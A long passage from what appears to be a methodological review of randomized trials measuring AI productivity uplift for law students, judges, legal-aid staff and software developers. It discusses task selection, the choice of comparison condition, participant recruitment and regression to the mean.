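The release's omissions all make the product look better. It leaves out o1-preview's larger gains in quality, that model's productivity gains of up to 140%, the mixed evidence on accuracy and the lack of any improvement in the non-disclosure agreement. vLex presents the trial as an independent test and does not mention that it gave the students free accounts. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose this, and add that OpenAI did the same and that neither company gave money.

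The release puts the most emphasis on the hallucination counts. Its subtitle says that Vincent AI produces "even fewer than humans". This claim rests on three hallucinations with Vincent AI and four without AI, the most even split possible for a total of seven. The early abstract described the numbers for Vincent AI and for unaided students as roughly the same.

The difference between three hallucinations with one tool and eleven with the other is more interesting, but it is weak evidence that the tools differ. If each of the fourteen had been equally likely to occur with either tool, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if one careless student was responsible for several. The registration also didn't include a count of hallucinations among its outcomes. Even so, three hallucinations in about 250 assignments is a low number,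 which is somewhat reassuring.

vLex goes further and treats the result as proof that Vincent AI's "transparency safeguards" protect users from invented sources. The trial could not have shown this. Vincent AI and o1-preview differed in the underlying model, the legal database and the prompts, all at once. To find out what the database contributed, the researchers would have needed another group using GPT-4o without it.

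The release also quotes a passage praising the polish of AI-assisted writing. That passage describes work done with either tool and comes from a review in which the readers knew which students had used AI.

The students who used Vincent AI worked faster and wrote better, but vLex's conclusion is about lawyers, and no lawyers took part in the trial. The students worked on separate assignments, with no client changing the instructions and no opponent to answer. They used the autumn 2024 version of Vincent AI, and the published abstract gives that year beside the product's name.

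### Checking court files

Legal drafting has no single right answer, so graders have to use judgment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues chose a task that can be marked right or wrong in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court can rule for the company that sued, which is called a default judgment. Staff are supposed to check first that the company's papers meet the legal requirements, and at the Superior Court of Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. The team audited 188 default judgments that court had granted and found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

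The team built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and highlights the supporting passages in the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed twelve cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

Students with the tool judged the requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9% less time on each. They gained most where they had to search many pages for the answer. For instance, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment, but only from 90% to 91% on whether the company had asked for more than its original complaint claimed.

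Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. When students without the tool objected to the stated size of the debt, they were right 30% of the time, compared with 57% for students with it. Fewer false alarms mainly benefit companies with valid claims. People being sued benefit more when reviewers catch bad cases, but the evidence on that is limited. In reviews involving the gravest defects, students with the tool rejected nine of eleven cases and students without it rejected eight of eleven. For excessive requests, students with the tool rejected seventeen of eighteen and students without it rejected eleven of eighteen, but Worledge and colleagues caution that one or two cases account for the difference.

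On every requirement, the tool alone scored within three percentage points of the students who used it. The students caught most of its errors, so they must also have overruled it in some cases where it was right. In other cases, they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that an unaided student got right.

The trial gave unaided reviewers easier conditions than court staff have. They had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include, and more than twice as much time as staff. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which was usually correct. But court staff have months of practice that the students lacked, so they might gain less from the tool.

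The form of the help also seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with reading legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. One plausible reason is that readers can judge a highlighted passage as they read it, while careful readers still have to check a summary against the complaint.

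### Working without AI afterwards

A firm that trains junior lawyers also cares about what they can do when the AI is switched off. Four Minnesota professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz, published a trial of this in April 2026 with about 100 second- and third-year students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft, sets out the four stages:

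| Stage | Time limit | Who had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating a legal rule, from five supplied sources | 75 minutes | Treatment arm only |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions, without notes | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the subject was restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it is sold, a topic few students would have known. In the first stage, students with AI finished sooner and did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. These students also outperformed the control arm on the second memo, which everyone wrote without AI, contrary to the professors' preregistered prediction that they would understand the law less well after using AI.

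Minnesota Law suggests that early use of AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. Schwarcz told Law360, in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer." A simpler explanation is that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those in the treatment arm had better notes, which AI had helped them write. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of what students had learned, because students answered them without notes, but six questions can detect only large differences in understanding.

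In the last stage, AI tended to improve weak memos and make strong ones slightly worse. Some of this would happen with any revision, because very low and very high first scores are partly due to luck in grading and tend to move towards the average when graders score the memos again. Every student had AI for the revision, so the trial has no control arm that could separate this effect from harm done by the AI.

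### Legal-aid staff and judges

Fewer studies involve legal professionals, and most of those cannot measure uplift. Worledge and colleagues mention one by Tan and colleagues (2025), in which software lawyers saved substantial time checking dataset licences, but it included only four lawyers and did not quantify changes in accuracy.

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people working in legal aid, which serves clients who can't afford a lawyer, up to two months of paid AI tools. These included ChatGPT with GPT-4, CoCounsel and Claude 3, according to Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*. At the end, 90% of participants reported higher productivity, though Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports that only about a quarter described the increase as medium to high.

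Everyone in Chien and Kim's pilot had AI, so there was no control arm for the tools themselves. Chien and Kim randomly chose some participants to also receive "concierge support": office hours, personal assistance and examples of how colleagues used the tools. Those participants had significantly better outcomes on a range of measures. The study is therefore good evidence that support helps people who already have AI, but weak evidence about how much the AI helps.

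The largest trial took place in Pakistan's courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomized 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three arms. One arm received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control arm received only the general course.

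Judges given the tool with specific training used it four times as much as judges given the tool with the general course. According to the chat logs, the specific training moved judges towards improving and summarizing text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

Districts with more exposure to trained judges also resolved more cases. Districts with the median level of exposure resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than those with none, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals fell slightly, and a measure of writing quality rose slightly. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that the courts saved about $38.50 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT, or at least $10 under conservative assumptions.

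The figures for use are more reliable than the figure for cases, because the trial randomly assigned judges to the three arms but court statistics count cases by district. A district's exposure can depend on how many of its judges signed up as well as on the random assignment, and districts where many signed up might have been improving anyway. Mehmood and colleagues tested whether more and less exposed districts were similar before the trial, and the result for cases held up under several other checks.

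The design also changed. The original plan was for 800 judges in two rounds about eight months apart. AEA RCT Registry's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024) records that the team randomized 980 judges in February 2024 and randomized again in April. A later update describes a second wave of 580 in October.

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and only a quarter of the judges in the trial were familiar with tools like ChatGPT when it began. The 6.3% increase there is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI in a well-staffed court whose judges already use it. But unlike the student trials, this trial could measure whether faster work on documents leads to more finished cases. The 6.3% increase is much smaller than the productivity gains on students' assignments, which is unsurprising because a case also has to wait for hearings, witnesses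 and the other side.

### How far the legal evidence reaches

The most consistent finding across these trials is that AI saves time. Students worked faster with GPT-4, o1-preview, Vincent AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Los Angeles tool, and they usually saved between an eighth and a third of their time on the drafting assignments. The time included whatever checking the students chose to do, but a lawyer who has to defend the work in court may check more.

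The evidence on quality is less settled. Students' work improved little with GPT-4 but clearly with models from 2024 and 2025, which fits the general progress of AI. Nobody gave an old and a new model to comparable students on the same assignments, so we can only guess how much of the difference comes from the models.

Accuracy improved mainly where users could check the answer against material in front of them. They could do this with the court files in Los Angeles, where the tool highlighted the relevant passages, and with o1-preview on the single complaint. These trials show no comparable gain for open legal research, about which sellers make some of their largest claims. A lawyer who asks whether any court has ever ruled a certain way can't confirm the answer by looking at one page.

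The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and o1-preview in September 2024. The newest models in any of these trials, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in the first half of 2025, so they were about a year and a half old by December 2026.

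## Choosing the tasks and the comparison condition

Anyone designing a trial has to decide where the tasks will come from and what the control arm will work with. Either decision can turn a large uplift into a small one, even with the same AI and users. In the legal trials, for example, researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and the results varied with the tasks they wrote.

### Where the tasks come from

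Researchers who set the tasks themselves can give everyone the same work and grade it against one answer key. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked freelance developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data. The developers could also see the tests their program had to pass.

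Set tasks can also lower the estimate. A lawyer who would normally give the tool her firm's old memos can't do that on a fictional matter, and a ten-minute exercise may end before the tool has saved as much time as it took to explain the problem.

Another option is to draw tasks from records of real work. This keeps researchers from favouring neat problems, but the result then depends on when people did the work. METR separates "old tasks", which fill a typical day before AI is available, from "new tasks", which fill it afterwards, and argues that

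*uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks*

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where the gain on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. The researcher in the earlier example who built dashboards with AI fits this pattern, since she gained threefold on new tasks, 1.5 times in value and nothing on old tasks. A trial that samples last month's work from a team that already uses AI will include many Cadillac tasks.

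Participants can also bring their own tasks. They know the background and care about the result, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But participants who are keen on AI may bring the tasks it does best, which raises the estimate of its benefit. Others may leave those tasks out because they dread having to do them by hand, and this lowers the estimate.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was distinguishable from zero. Differences in the tasks probably explain part of the gap, but programmers outside the laboratory also have to deal with old code, colleagues and reviewers. The setting accounted for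 only about 36% of the variation between studies.

The choice of tasks can even change a trial's result from benefit to harm. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarizes a study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), who found that AI helped with some tasks and did harm on others. They called this pattern a "jagged frontier." The frontier is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. A firm that tested tasks from only one side would therefore want to use the tool everywhere or ban it, depending on which side it tested.

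### Sampling a job

A trial meant to describe a whole job needs a list of the job's tasks to sample from, as a pollster needs a list of voters.

Time sheets and calendars are a better source for this list than a manager's memory, because they include meetings and corrections that people don't usually think of as tasks. The list should also cover work that the tool creates for other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A trial that timed only the coding would have missed the extra review and revision.

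The next step is to weight each task. Here is an invented week for a junior associate:

| Task | Share of her time | Time saved with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents | 5% | 50% |
| Standard letters | 5% | 40% |
| First drafts of memos | 10% | 30% |
| Legal research | 25% | 10% |
| Reviewing contracts | 20% | 5% |
| Calls and meetings | 25% | 0% |
| Revising work after a partner's comments | 10% | −10% |

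A seller who tests only the first three tasks can truthfully report an average uplift of 40%. Across the whole week, weighted by time, the average uplift is 10%. The first three tasks contribute 7.5 points of that, research and contract review add 3.5, and revisions subtract 1, perhaps because she knows a draft less well if she didn't write it. Only the 10% figure measures how much of her week the tool would free.

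Few trials can test every task on the list, so the designer draws a sample. One way is to pick random moments from last month's time sheets and take the task the associate was doing at each one. This samples tasks in proportion to the time they take, so a simple average of the percentage savings estimates the time-weighted average.

Weighting by time assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same mix of work would take her 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, a speedup of about 1.8 times. METR's Thomas Kwa instead uses a standard economic model in which extra code still adds value when other work doesn't keep pace, but each addition is worth less. With half the time spent on coding, total output is multiplied by the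 square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa also tests other assumptions, because nobody knows how well code can substitute for the rest of AI research. Both figures would be too high if much of the extra code has little value.

A pilot should come before the main trial, to remove tasks that can't show a difference. If nobody can finish a task with or without AI, both arms score zero (a floor effect). If almost everyone succeeds unaided, there is little room to improve (a ceiling effect). The Los Angeles court trial came close to a ceiling on one question, which unaided students got right 90% of the time. The designer should drop or adjust tasks based on how people perform without AI, never because the pilot showed a disappointing uplift. Scoring the steps of a long task separately also helps, since people who fail to finish may have completed different numbers of steps. One of the practitioners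 interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested running AI agents through a draft study as stand-in participants. That could cheaply expose a broken task, but it wouldn't show how people would behave.

Finally, the designer fixes the list of tasks and publishes or registers it before seeing any results, as Magesh and colleagues did with their legal questions. Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost and make trials easier to compare. But researchers might then settle on whatever is easiest to measure.

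### METR's trial on developers' own work

In their 2025 trial for METR, Becker and colleagues used a fixed list of tasks from real work. They recruited 16 experienced developers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

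Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything longer than about two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues used this order to avoid a weakness of earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by leading people to split their work into smaller pieces.

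When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When it was not allowed, they could still use search engines. They recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The measure was

*S = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed − 1*

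so a negative number means that AI saved time. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

| Who estimated the effect | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The measured slowdown was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%, but the analysis adjusted for the tasks where AI was allowed being, by chance, slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Developers could ignore the AI, and did so on about one in six of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the team examined, so the 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI.

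The AI slowed developers down even though using it was optional. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line was there to support old data.

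The slowdown was greater on familiar kinds of task, which fits the explanation that the developers' expertise left little for the AI to add. One developer, who had never used a feature of the version-control system Git, thought that AI saved three hours on it. But these comparisons are only suggestive, as Becker and colleagues warn, because they split 246 tasks into small groups.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Inexperience with the tool therefore doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, though much longer practice might still help. Several developers said that being in a study sometimes led them to overuse AI.

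The tasks were real, but they weren't representative of the developers' job. They were smaller than the developers' usual work and left out design discussions and code review. The small number of participants is another limitation. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) observe in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that studies in which developers bring their own work are more realistic but smaller.

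METR considered the evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, because the interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero but is far from the developers' estimates. People do not always overestimate how much AI helps them, however. In the web-server trial, participants guessed that Copilot had made them about 35% more productive, which was less than the measured gain.

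The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools did not speed up these developers on these tasks. It is a poor guide to work in unfamiliar code or to today's much stronger agents. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better AI might reverse the result.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to find out whether this had happened. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on it the following February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The method was the same, but the pay was $50 an hour.

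AI changed the time per task by an estimated −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. The −4% is puzzling because the new recruits' projects included smaller and younger ones, where AI should save more time if METR's explanations for the 2025 slowdown are right.

METR doesn't trust either estimate. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and those who expected AI to help most were the most likely to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

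Leaving tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has four tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 38, a saving of 37%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. The coin flip still assigns the remaining tasks fairly, but the result no longer covers the developer's whole workload.

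Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious problem because the coin flip made the two groups of tasks comparable, and losing tasks from one group undoes that. If people abandon the slowest unaided tasks, the average completion time without AI will look too short.

The lower pay probably made refusals more common. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but it cut the pay while the tools were improving, so the trial can't separate the two causes.

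Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer who does something else for two hours while an agent works may or may not count those hours as time spent on the task, and counting them makes AI look slower than it was.

METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its own estimates probably understated the gain. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected posts that presented the −18% as a finding that AI makes developers 18% more productive.

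A reanalysis supports METR's view that withholding tasks biased the estimated speedup downward. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were more extreme cases of the same kind, leaving them out would have lowered the average speedup, but we can't tell by how much from the submitted tasks.

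### Six alternatives and what METR did next

METR listed six other ways to study the question, each of which avoids some of these problems:

| Method | What it avoids | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Some of the refusals | A short burst of work may be untypical |
| Data on ordinary use, such as code histories and agent transcripts | Asking anyone to give up AI | No assigned comparison group |
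| Better questionnaires | The expense of a trial | People still have to guess |
| Tasks fixed by the researchers | Withheld tasks | Less like real work |
| Tests of agents working alone | Recruiting people | No measure of what a person gains |
| Random assignment of developers instead of tasks | Some of the withheld tasks | More refusals, and less power to detect an effect |

METR has since tried several of them. The survey of 349 technical workers described earlier used more careful questions about value. According to METR, in February 2026 its staff member Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts from the agent Claude Code to put an upper bound on how much time agents saved METR's staff.

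In a larger study of ordinary use, a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. No control group did the same research without AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

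METR returned to random assignment with a fixed task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, so it is weak evidence about research in general. But because everyone had AI, METR could randomize without asking anyone to work unaided, a requirement that had undermined its previous trial.

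### What the control arm works with

The 1.8 times measures what the newer model adds for people who already have the older one, which is also a different effect from the one METR studied in 2025. The same performance with AI can give different values for uplift depending on the comparison condition, so researchers need to choose that condition as deliberately as they choose the AI.

In this invented example, associates with a new AI tool score 80 out of 100 on a set of assignments:

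| Comparison condition | Question it answers | Score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | What does AI contribute in total? | 60 | +20 |
| Internet only | What does the tool add to what anyone can look up? | 64 | +16 |
| An older model | What does the upgrade add? | 72 | +8 |
| Ordinary tools | What would change if the firm bought this tool? | 74 | +6 |
| A human colleague | Is the tool better than a second person? | 77 | +3 |
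| AI alone | What does the lawyer add to the AI? | 78 | +2 |

A "no AI" condition is hard to define. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before Copilot, so even the earliest Copilot trials compared one kind of software help with another. Researchers have to specify which existing features they will switch off.

Giving the control arm only the internet suits questions about what information people can already find. But search engines now use generative AI. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines in their no-AI condition and acknowledged that some use AI. A designer who wants to exclude AI has to choose a search engine without AI answers or block those answers.

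For a firm deciding whether to buy a tool, the useful comparison is with what its staff would otherwise use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who took up agents that run from the command line, a text window for giving a computer instructions. The researchers estimate that these engineers merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so this is an estimate of what the agents added to existing AI help. They chose whether to adopt the agents, so the figure needs more caution than one from a trial. The researchers also note that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

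Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomized version of the ordinary-tools comparison. Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of its agent Claude Code. The control group could use any tools they liked. A quarter of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code. For data analysis, the figures were 35% and 42%. After six months, the researchers given Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so that result may change.

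Because so many people in the control group used AI, the 14% is the effect of offering free access to one agent to people who had other options, not of AI itself.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that most randomized field experiments on coding compare having AI with not having it. Comparisons between models are less common. An older model is a good control when the decision is whether to upgrade, but the researcher needs to be sure that the provider won't withdraw it before the trial ends.

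Some studies give the control arm access to human experts. Their results are hard to interpret unless the researchers count the experts' hours as well as the participants'. For example, a lawyer working with a colleague may do nearly as well as a lawyer working with AI, but cost twice as much in wages.

Comparing a person who has AI with the AI alone measures the person's contribution. *Cyborg evals* suggests tracking this gap as models improve. If a model alone can do everything that a person using it can do, the person no longer adds anything to that task. The gap can be small even when the AI helps the person a lot. In the Los Angeles court trial, the tool alone did about as well as the students who used it, but the students did better with it than without it.

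### As AI use spreads

Working without AI was close to normal for most professionals in early 2023, but a trial condition that requires it is becoming artificial. In Anthropic's surveys of quantitative social scientists, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. A trial that banned agents for such researchers over those months would, by October, have been depriving about twice as many participants of a tool they normally used as it had in March.

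People who agree to such a ban are increasingly unusual, as METR's follow-up showed, and those who do agree may work badly under it. One developer compared going back to unaided work to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. Someone who has delegated routine code for a year may now write it more slowly. The trial would then overstate how much that developer has gained compared with a world where AI had never arrived. It would correctly measure the short-term harm of losing the tool, which matters to a firm planning for an outage. METR also expects trials without AI to become more expensive, because the tasks people now do with AI take so much effort by hand.

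Updating the comparison condition as ordinary practice changes solves most of these problems but hides the total change. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose that each of four successive models cuts the time for a set of tasks by 20% compared with the one before. Each trial shows a modest gain, but with the fourth model the tasks take only 41% of the original time. Researchers can track the total across a series of trials by adding a small third arm that always uses the same old model on the same tasks, for as long as that model remains available.

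## Recruiting participants and measuring differences in skill

The people in a trial affect its result as much as the tasks do, because uplift depends on both their expertise in the field and their skill with AI. Expertise determines how well a lawyer can write a memo unaided and whether she notices legal errors in a draft. Skill with AI means knowing what to ask, which documents to supply and which answers to check. Studies often measure one of these skills and draw conclusions about the other.

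Expertise raises a person's score both with and without AI. Skill with AI raises only the score with it. These invented scores out of 100 show how easily the two can be confused:

| | No AI | AI, little practice with it | AI, much practice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law student | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Senior lawyer | 80 | 80 | 90 |

A trial might compare students who use chatbots every day with senior lawyers who never do, and find that AI raises the students' scores by 20 points and the lawyers' by zero. If senior lawyers with as much chatbot practice as the students would gain ten points, then half of the gap comes from that practice, and it would be wrong to conclude that AI has nothing to offer experts.

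### Students in place of professionals

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recruited law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly." In the 2023 GPT-4 trial, sixty students cost about $18,000 in fees. The assignments took each student 7.7 hours on average, so sixty lawyers at an assumed $300 an hour would have cost about $139,000. Some narrow specialties may not have sixty suitable people to recruit.

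Recruiting students instead of practising experts can make a trial overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps experts. Students do worse unaided, so the AI has more room to help them, but they are also less likely to catch its mistakes, which could make it less helpful or even harmful. A trial with students also leaves out the old memos, templates and habits that make a practising lawyer faster without AI. Student volunteers also differ from typical students. Choi and colleagues point out that theirs attended a highly selective law school and knowingly signed up for a study about AI, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most lawyers.

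Students are a reasonable choice if the question is about trainees, or about which of two tools is better. If the question is about experienced staff, one inexpensive check is to have fifteen or twenty professionals do the same assignments. That is too few to estimate precisely how much the AI helps professionals, but enough to show whether the students' unaided work is anywhere near professional standard.

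Employers can avoid the problem by studying their own staff. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees observed that companies often introduce a tool in stages anyway, because they can't give it to everybody at once. If a company picks the first group at random, it gets a trial with real professionals at little extra cost.

Requiring people to do some work before the random draw also helps. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a trial of AI advice to small businesses in Kenya, accepted only entrepreneurs who had completed three surveys over three months. People who were going to lose interest mostly did so before they were assigned to an arm, when their leaving couldn't make the arms differ. Of the 640 who remained, 97% completed all four follow-up surveys. The drawback is that the result describes unusually persistent people.

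### Who gains most

The best-known early studies found that AI helped weaker performers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,200 customer-support agents as a software company introduced an assistant built on an early GPT model, mostly in 2020 and 2021. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). New and less skilled agents resolved about a third more issues per hour, while the most experienced saw almost no gain. One explanation for this difference is that the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to everyone else. The study was not a randomized trial, because the company introduced the tool in stages without choosing at random who got it first.

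In a randomized trial, Noy and Zhang (2023) had 453 college-educated professionals, such as managers and grant writers, complete two short writing assignments, and offered half of them ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised graders' scores by 18%. According to Choi and colleagues, people who had written a poor first piece improved in both speed and quality, while those who had written a good one only got faster.

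The Kenyan trial by Otis and colleagues found the opposite. Entrepreneurs in the treatment arm could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp, and the control arm received business guides, which hardly anyone used. The researchers planned in advance to compare entrepreneurs above and below the median on earlier revenue and profit. The assistant had no detectable effect on average. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker half perform nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger half perform over 15% better.

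Both halves asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker entrepreneurs were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more. Stronger ones chose ideas that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts. This may explain why the early studies had different results. A support agent or a writer can often use the AI's text unchanged, but an entrepreneur has to judge which of about twenty suggestions would work.

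The results of a much larger trial at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba seem to match those of the early studies. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of them an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access raised average customer ratings by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But when the researchers sorted agents into fifths by their ratings in the month before the trial, the lowest fifth appeared to gain 0.81 points and the highest fifth to lose 0.28.

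There is less evidence on established experts. In METR's late-2025 trial, each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, which allows some comparison between individuals. TFD estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most, compared with 7% on average. The analysis gives no margins of error and doesn't relate the speedups to expertise, so we can't tell from it whether the better developers gained more.

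### How luck makes weak performers improve

Regression to the mean, the problem that made the law students' revised memos hard to interpret, may also affect several of these findings. People with low scores have had more bad luck than average, so they tend to do better next time whatever happens in between.

Regression to the mean is greatest when test scores are pure luck. If researchers split people at the median score on such a test, the lower half will average about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. On a second test, both halves will average about the mean, so the lower half will appear to have gained 0.8 standard deviations and the upper half to have lost as much, even without any AI.

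Real tests measure some skill, which makes the problem smaller. If *r* is the correlation between two unaided scores, then:

*apparent gain of the lower half = 0.8 × (1 − r)*

With a correlation of 0.5, the lower half gains 0.4 standard deviations by luck alone. Now suppose that an AI tool really does help, and that it adds 0.4 standard deviations to everybody's second score:

| | First test, nobody has AI | Second test, control arm | Second test, AI arm | Change in AI arm | True uplift |
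|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Upper half | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

The true uplift is the same for weak and strong performers, but someone who looked only at the change in the AI arm would conclude that AI helps weak performers greatly and strong ones not at all.

The remedy is to give everyone the same unaided pre-test before the random draw, group both arms into bands by score, and compare treated and control participants within each band. Luck on the pre-test then affects both sides of the comparison equally. Some error remains because a noisy pre-test puts some strong people in the weak band and some weak people in the strong band, which makes real differences in uplift between skill levels look smaller. Using a longer pre-test or averaging several reduces this error.

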